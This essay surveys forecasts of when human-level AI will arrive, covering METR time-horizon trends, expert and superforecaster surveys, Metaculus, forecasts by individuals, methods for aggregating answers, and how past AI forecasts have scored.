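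Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. METR took a step in this direction in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work.

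The human times also have problems. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that they come from a very small and biased sample of people. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Ignoring failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for those attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that changes all the times by the same proportion does not affect the doubling time. But if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look too short relative to the easier ones, and the doubling time would be wrong. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

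Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Marcus also calls 50% a low bar, since unreliability is the main weakness of these systems. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that it expects the same trend there because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. This reply supports the doubling time but gives little information about how long the 99% horizon is. By the formula above, Claude Opus 4.5's 99% horizon would be about 7 seconds. That estimate is unreliable because it is so far from the data, but it shows how much the headline figure depends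 on accepting frequent failure.

The most serious doubt is whether gains on METR's tasks carry over to ordinary work. The tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and METR says that most jobs are messier. The AI agents it tested did worse on its messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of a program scoring it. METR also advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire who doesn't know the project.

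OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents on its researchers' own tasks rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Putting those rates into METR's formula, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, in line with METR's trend, though from a much lower level.

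By the same rough calculation, the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. This calculation extends the curve well below two hours, but Naam also gets 16 minutes using OpenAI's fuller data and allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Naam's figure for Google is about 9 minutes. So METR's expectation that reliability will improve as fast as the 50% horizon may not hold for real work.

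Naam calculates that an 80% horizon inferred from ECI scores would be 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured, since an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast as METR's outsiders. If the full tenfold difference applied, a factor of three or four would remain for messiness and other causes.

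A top ECI score doesn't guarantee good office work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Models seem particularly weak at judgment. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

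### Why neither measure covers every skill

HLMI requires machines to do every task, but neither measure could show that they still lacked a particular skill. A model's software horizon could reach a century even if the model couldn't wire a house, and the ECI leaves out any ability for which nobody has built a benchmark. Like benchmarks generally, both measures favor tasks that a computer can score, which makes progress look more complete than it is.

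Neither scale has a point that marks human-level AI. The ECI isn't tied to human performance. METR's scale is, but people carry out projects that last decades, and completing software tasks of any particular length wouldn't show that a machine can do everything people do.

An extrapolated date therefore applies only to the kind of task used to measure the trend. If the horizon for another skill were a thousand times shorter but doubled just as often, it would reach any given length ten doublings later, which is 40 months at the faster pace and almost six years at the slower one. If that horizon weren't growing, the formula would give no date.

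## When do forecasters expect human-level AI?

Trends in software tasks cannot show when a machine will have every human skill, so estimates of the date rely on forecasters' judgement. A median forecast is the middle answer of a group, or the year by which one forecaster gives a 50% chance. Group medians for human-level AI range from about 2029 to 2098. Much of that spread comes from what people meant by the term and how researchers asked the question, though experts also disagree when they answer the same question.

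### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio (2026), the team emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five major conferences or in one leading journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

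AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how the team tries to stop people with strong opinions from dominating the sample. The team writes to every author it can find, pays respondents (about $50 each in 2023), sends reminders, and describes the topic only as the future of AI progress.

| Answers collected | Researchers | Median year for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
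| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 survey, taken before ChatGPT's release, and the 2023 survey, taken after it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that ChatGPT surprised the researchers as much as everyone else.

The FAOL date has moved too, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The gap between the two dates has shrunk from 105 years to 69 and then 56. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report on the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues point out two differences between the questions besides the words "task" and "occupation". Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question came after questions about automating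 particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver. Someone who has just thought about how hard it would be to replace a surgeon may well give a later date for replacing everyone.

The researchers gave their latest answers two years ago, before any AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem, and this survey doesn't show how much their views have changed since. AI Impacts says there is little reason to think such forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

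### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP is more up to date. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) lists the panel's initial members as 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, who have a strong measured record of predicting world events, and 1,400 members of the public.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when that would happen if it did. The median expert put the chance at 80% and, assuming it happened, gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also put the chance at 80% and, on the same assumption, gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2047.

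It would be a mistake to summarise this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, because that year leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. The overall chance by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

and the overall chance by 2065 is

0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6

For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% that experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, so their overall median falls in 2057 if the chance rises in a straight line between those years. The superforecasters' overall median must also be later than their conditional median of 2047, but how much later depends on how they spread their probability over later years.

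Multiplying two medians gives only an approximation, because the middle answers to the two questions may come from different people. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI this century at 95%, 80% and 50%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it happens, at 20%, 90% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 19%, 72% and 25%, and the median of those is 25%. The Institute could avoid this error by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

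The panelists are also forecasting how their colleagues will vote. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks most colleagues won't call it AGI until 2045 should answer 2045. Some experts may therefore expect the technology earlier than the 2050 figure suggests.

Some panelists probably expect AI to have enormous effects even if it fails the panel's AGI test. In the same survey, experts gave an average chance of 35% that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as agriculture, the survey's example of a "technology of the millennium". By the calculation above, the panel's chance of an agreed AGI by 2039 is about 20%. Part of the difference arises because the 35% is an average, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the 20% comes from medians.

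The panel also expected AI to improve more slowly than recent trends imply. Panelists forecast when a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. That horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Eight hours is about 2.4 doublings from 1.5, so the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027 if it doubled every seven months, and in February 2027 if it doubled every four months. Forecasters who expect software progress to be slower than the trend implies will probably also give late dates for AGI.

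### A panel result that people misread

The Institute's announcement of the panel's first results wrongly said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Experts had read three descriptions of the world at that date, with slow, moderate or rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

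The question actually asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for reality. An expected share of votes is different from a probability. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, would answer 23% while giving rapid progress no chance. Another expert might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist would call it rapid, and otherwise expect none to. The average share that expert expects is also 23%, but the most likely share is zero, and the question didn't explain which to give.

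Readers raised the problem in November 2025, and the Institute corrected both the report and the announcement, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid description. Readers had also objected that the original wording left out the phrase "best matching". Panelists had to choose one of the three descriptions even if none fitted, so a panelist who expected AI to stall completely would still have had to choose the slow one. Even that description was ambitious by the standards of the time. It described AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours.

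For the AGI question in the 2026 survey, respondents estimated the chance that a majority will agree, which avoids this mistake. The 80% is therefore a probability, but of majority agreement rather than of AGI itself.

### Metaculus and other polls

Forecasters on open websites give much earlier dates. Anthony (2020) put the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* to users of Metaculus, a platform where anyone can make a forecast and update it as news arrives. To count, a single system must pass a long Turing test, assemble a complicated model car and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming. These criteria include some physical skill but cover much less than "every task".

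At the end of October 2025, the median answer on Metaculus was June 2033, and half of the forecasts' probability lay between October 2028 and June 2045. By late July 2026, when about 1,800 people had answered, the median was 8 November 2030, more than two and a half years earlier. The median for a "weakly general" system, which has to pass easier tests, was September 2027. These forecasts predate the proofs of the Navier–Stokes singularity and the Riemann hypothesis.

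AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 from participants in an earlier round of its forecasting exercise. The project uses AI Impacts' term, HLMI, but defines it as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, which leaves out manual work. The participants were also self-selected, and people who enjoy forecasting AI may be unusually impressed by it.

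The most recent poll of researchers is also small. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. The first two groups make up 46.6%, so the median respondent expected AGI by about 2029. With so few respondents, each percentage could easily be off by eight or nine points, even if they were a random sample of researchers.

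The poll also shows how LEAP's voting rule can delay its AGI date. If LEAP's members had the same views as these researchers, more than a fifth would already say AGI exists, but the question wouldn't resolve until another 28% of the panel agreed.

### Individual forecasts

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that AGI might come in five to ten years, possibly at the lower end. In October 2026, *'It's Soon'* in The Free Press Journal reported that he now expected it within two to three years. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

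Shane Legg, Hassabis's co-founder, uses the lower bar of minimal AGI. On 25 November 2026, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate. The two men's dates are consistent, since a machine should match a typical person before it covers the whole range of human thought.

Heads of AI companies are worth listening to because they see their own unreleased models before anyone else does, but they also raise money from investors, who give more when AGI looks close. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. LEAP's organisers contrast forecasts like his with those of their panel, whose median expert expected much less progress.

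Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel attributes the change largely to how quickly AI advanced in mathematics.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil still saw about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI would speed up its own development so much that it became better than any human expert.

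In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Alexander gives a 50% chance that it would then take less than ten years for AI to do even half of that work in practice. So even if AGI arrives in 2034, Alexander's median, AI might not change most offices until the 2040s.

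| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system | 2030 |
| AI Futures Project's participants | Earlier exercise | Better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Scott Alexander | Undated | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
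| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Panel majority agrees AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Panel majority agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100; about 2057 overall |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | FAOL | 2098 |

### How the wording changes the answer

Definitions explain much of the order in the table. Forecasts that include all physical work, or a vote by other people, are mostly at the bottom, and those that cover only thinking are mostly at the top. But changing the wording can move the forecast date by decades even when the definition stays the same.

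AI Impacts asks about HLMI in two ways. It asks half of its respondents in how many years there will be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and asks the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with settled beliefs should give consistent answers to both questions.

In practice, the two halves gave very different answers. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The median respondent asked to name a year put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2043. The median respondent asked for probabilities gave HLMI only a 30% chance by 2043 and a 50% chance by 2063. AI Impacts assigned people to the two versions at random, so differences between the groups of people cannot explain the 20-year gap. The published figure of 2047 combines both halves.

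The same thing happened with single occupations. When asked for the year by which a retail salesperson's job had a 50% chance of being automated, about 85% of people named a year before 2043. Among people who were given the year 2043 and asked for the probability, the median answer was 50%.

Adamczewski suggests that if trivial changes in wording move the answers so much, experts may have no stable opinion about the date, and it may be wrong to say that they disagree. A researcher who works on image recognition, for example, has little reason to have settled on a year for the automation of all human labour before being surveyed.

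### How analysts turn many answers into one date

Each respondent gives only three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 years and 90% in 50 years. Analysts draw a smooth curve through or near those points to estimate that person's probability for every year. Then they combine all the curves into one.

AI Impacts combines them by averaging the probabilities for each year:

F(y) = (F₁(y) + F₂(y) + … + Fₙ(y)) / n

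Here Fᵢ(y) is respondent i's probability that HLMI will exist by year y, and n is the number of respondents. The headline date is the year when F(y) reaches 50%.

Averaging the respondents' answers would be misleading because a few people entered enormous numbers. When asked how many years it would take for FAOL to become 50% likely, respondents gave a mean answer of about 784,000 years and a median of 70 years.

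The median of the probabilities is a reasonable alternative to the average, and the two can differ greatly when opinion is lopsided. Suppose six of ten researchers give a 2% chance of HLMI by some year and the other four give 80%. The average is about 33% and the median is 2%. Adamczewski found this kind of split in the FAOL answers. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of researchers put the probability close to zero and another put it close to one, so the average describes hardly any of them.

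Another method converts each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of answers. This gives more weight to extreme answers than an ordinary average does. If two people answer 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the odds method gives 3.2%. If the first person's answer falls to 0.1%, the ordinary average barely changes, to 5.05%, but the odds method gives 1.0%. The method doesn't work if anyone answers 0% or 100%, as many respondents did.

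Adamczewski mainly objects to reducing the survey to a single median year. In the 2023 results, the researchers' average curve reached a 20% chance of HLMI in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. Someone who hears only "2047" misses the one-in-five chance within eight years.

The choice of which median to report also matters, because the median date for HLMI is earlier than the one for FAOL. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

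To prevent this, Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question, gives them equal weight and takes the median. The combined forecast puts the chance that full automation will be feasible at 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. For a one-sentence summary, Adamczewski suggests saying that experts think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

Reporting a range is a clear improvement, but the combined range assumes that researchers mean the same thing by automating every task and automating every occupation, even though they gave dates 69 years apart. If they mean different things, 2073 is not a forecast for either event. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in merging the questions and very low confidence that the median is better than the average, so the case for giving a range is much stronger than the case for this particular range.

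### Who answers

Frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, have been publishing less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Portfolio reports that their staff are therefore probably under-represented in the survey. This would make the survey's dates too late only if company researchers expect faster progress than academics do.

Evidence is mixed on whether experts' views differ according to their field and where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at frontier companies about explosive growth in AI's abilities. LEAP's organisers compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists and found significant differences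 in only 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Both results can be right, because only 20 of LEAP's industry members worked for one of five leading companies, and 25 interviews cannot represent a whole profession.

AI Impacts measured another bias directly in 2023. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and those who replied expected HLMI earlier. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

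### Where experts really disagree

Some of the disagreement remains even when everyone answers the same question. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 to name the year with a 50% chance of HLMI, 15% of them gave 2030 or earlier, and another 15% gave 2073 or later. They all read the same definition and instructions, and the survey's method of averaging doesn't affect individual answers.

Part of the disagreement is about whether current methods are enough. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough and 19.4% thought they would be. About 66% of all respondents said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have believed both that it needed a breakthrough and that it was here or close.

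Patel and Erdil disagree more about how far success in one field will spread to others. Patel takes the sudden progress in mathematics as a sign of what will happen in AI research and then everywhere else. Someone who thinks mathematics is unusually easy to automate, because a computer can check the answers, can accept the same results and still expect full automation to take until 2040 or later.

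## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1960s, and the early dates were much too early. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In 1958, Simon and Allen Newell, who together wrote some of the first AI programs, had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess forecast came true in 1997, 29 years late. It is less clear when the theorem forecast came true. In 1996 a program settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open for about 60 years, but a strict judge might not count the forecast as met until 2026.

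Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks led to today's AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. His forecast was much more accurate about the software than about the need for radiologists. In the Swedish mammography trial published in January 2026, a radiologist still looked at every scan.

Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Neither happened on time. In 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks that forecast as missed, along with Hinton's. By September the website had settled five of the 11 forecasts it tracks. Only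 one of the five came true, the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

One in five is a poor record, but the site picks the predictions that get the most attention, and those tend to be bold. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that makes predictions for the following year and later grades them, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018.

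So far, forecast dates for human-level AI can also be proven too early but not too late, because no one can show that a date was too late until human-level AI exists.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

In October 2026 Todd compared about 18 months of forecasts with events and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Todd had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and forecast that the best FrontierMath score would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The actual best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

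A different group did much better on the same test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's answers to a survey about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close, and one was too high.

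| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
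| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest's respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | AI Digest's respondents | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | AI Digest's respondents | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest's respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest's respondents | 2% | 0.6% |

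Both groups underestimated annualised revenue, which is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. Many of the AI Digest's respondents assumed that it would double or triple in 2025, but it grew almost fivefold. Todd's median forecast for December 2026, $225 billion for the leading companies, may be too high.

Part of the problem with benchmark forecasts was that Todd had not fully appreciated that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. Correcting this would not have been enough, because a forecast also depends on the starting score. At the end of 2024, one model, OpenAI's o3, raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. A year later, a forecaster might have assumed that the odds of a correct answer would grow by the same factor in 2026 as in 2025. The forecast for the end of 2026 would then be 96% if 2025 started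 at 2%, and 60% if it started at 24%.

Todd reports that most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and that AI got there in April. Todd had forecast six hours. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Three days before that survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' forecast for December was therefore 18 minutes longer than what a model had already achieved by May.

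In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, and by early March Cotra expected more than 100 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on its old task collection unreliable, so they can't be used to determine which of the two forecasts was better.

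### The mathematics forecast

The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months later. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

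Some people foresaw AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". At the beginning of 2025, Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. A rival company solved one about two months after that year and a half ended.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes how Dan Mayland, a member of the LEAP panel, estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. He gave 40% for 2030, influenced most by a remark by Hassabis. The panel's experts and superforecasters both had medians of about 20%.

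Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because of the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules, not because of anything about AI. The institute counts a problem as solved only when a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. A solution therefore had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. Forecasters who said "almost certainly not by 2027" will score very well, although AI produced the proof in 2026.

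The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035. The question also restricts what counts: the AI must work independently, and the proof must appear in a peer-reviewed journal. OpenAI's researchers guided the agents, so the Navier–Stokes result may not qualify.

The AI Impacts figure is harder to excuse, since journal delays can't explain a gap of 28 years. This doesn't mean researchers' forecasts are always this bad. After ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judged that, on the whole, the researchers had got the pace just right.

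### Which groups missed by most

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when company heads say six months, we should expect six to 18. This rule suits short forecasts. It would not have corrected Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, because even three times that period ended in 2025.

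An earlier tournament, held in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters, had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the chances each group gave to the scores AI later achieved on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and to its Olympiad gold medal. On average, experts gave these four outcomes a 24.6% chance and superforecasters 9.7%. For the gold medal alone, which AI won in July 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

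Superforecasters do seem to be skilled at forecasting other subjects. Across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered climate, weapons and disease, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat members of the public. They made the opposite mistake on green technology, expecting far more carbon capture than was built. Superforecasters often start from how rarely or slowly things have changed in the past, which works well for wars and treaties but badly for a quantity that doubles every few months.

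Even so, most individuals in the tournament were less accurate than two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because it is easy to be right when predicting that an economy won't change over 18 months. People who predicted no change in benchmarks were badly wrong. Forecasts of wider effects have erred in both directions. The AI Digest's respondents expected over three times as many Americans to name technology as the country's main problem as actually did. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* analyses an older contest with the same mixture of errors, in which forecasters underestimated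 benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The scenario includes many numerical predictions, so the project could check its accuracy.

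AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores each prediction by the speed of actual progress, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The overall score in February 2026 was about 0.65. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 0.75, but seven of them concern computing power, so the project averaged by category instead.

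The scenario's predictions varied in accuracy. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the prediction, at $20 billion against $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. Company valuations and AI's acceleration of AI research also fell short of the predictions. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the project's forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown on its published graph, which contained an error. Most of the descriptive predictions held up, including that agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. The race between companies was closer than predicted, with a lead of at most two months instead of three to nine.

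At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, full coding automation would take 32 months instead of 21, which moves it from the start of 2027 to about the end of that year. Superintelligence would move to mid-2029. The project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it adjusted the dates to mid-2028 for coding automation and mid-2030 for superintelligence.

Todd cites a later, higher estimate from the project of 70% to 90%. He also notes that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, while the scenario had the largest company earning $38 billion by then. In November Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario. Naam reaches the opposite verdict, finding the scenario's time horizons more than 100 times too long when compared with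 work inside OpenAI and Google. But those horizons referred to METR-style tasks, so his criticism applies more to how people read them than to the forecast.

### Do these scores carry over to human-level AI?

Since 2025, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks. Their dates for human-level AI may also be too late, but Todd's misses are weaker evidence of this than a list of them suggests, because they are not fully independent. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued, so anyone who misjudged it would have forecast too low on all three of FrontierMath, programming and revenue.

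Scoring forecasts before their target dates also tilts the count toward those that underestimated AI. In October, a forecast for December that AI had already passed was certainly too low, while one that AI had not yet reached could still come true. The 2054 forecast is on Todd's list only because the event came early. If AI had needed until 2080, nobody could have counted the error until after 2054. The misses are too big for this bias to explain them away.

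Todd's numbers also come mainly from mathematics, software and revenue over a year and a half. HLMI covers surgery and plumbing, where progress has been much slower.

People who forecast next year's benchmark scores well don't seem to share any particular view of the long run. Among the AI Digest's respondents, those who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected it sooner. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI, as Ege Erdil does. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the early questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

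*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) follows a group of forecasters whose predicted dates for AGI moved closer in 2023 and 2024, further away in 2025, and closer again in early 2026. Only one of them, Todd, moved to an earlier date during 2025, when FrontierMath scores were exceeding the forecasts of most of the LEAP panel.

People of every opinion also tend to be too sure. For *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025), readers answered questions about AI in 2027 by giving ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half could contain the answer.

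The few forecasts of general human-level AI that come due soon are the boldest. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four remain undecided. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists.

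## Could progress stall or speed up before every skill is matched?

A trend line can give a date only if AI keeps improving at a steady rate, and it may not. AI companies could run short of electricity or chips, or find that their methods cannot teach some skills. But AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, and the more of that work they do, the sooner new systems may arrive.

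### Power, chips and memory

Much of AI companies' progress has come from using more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

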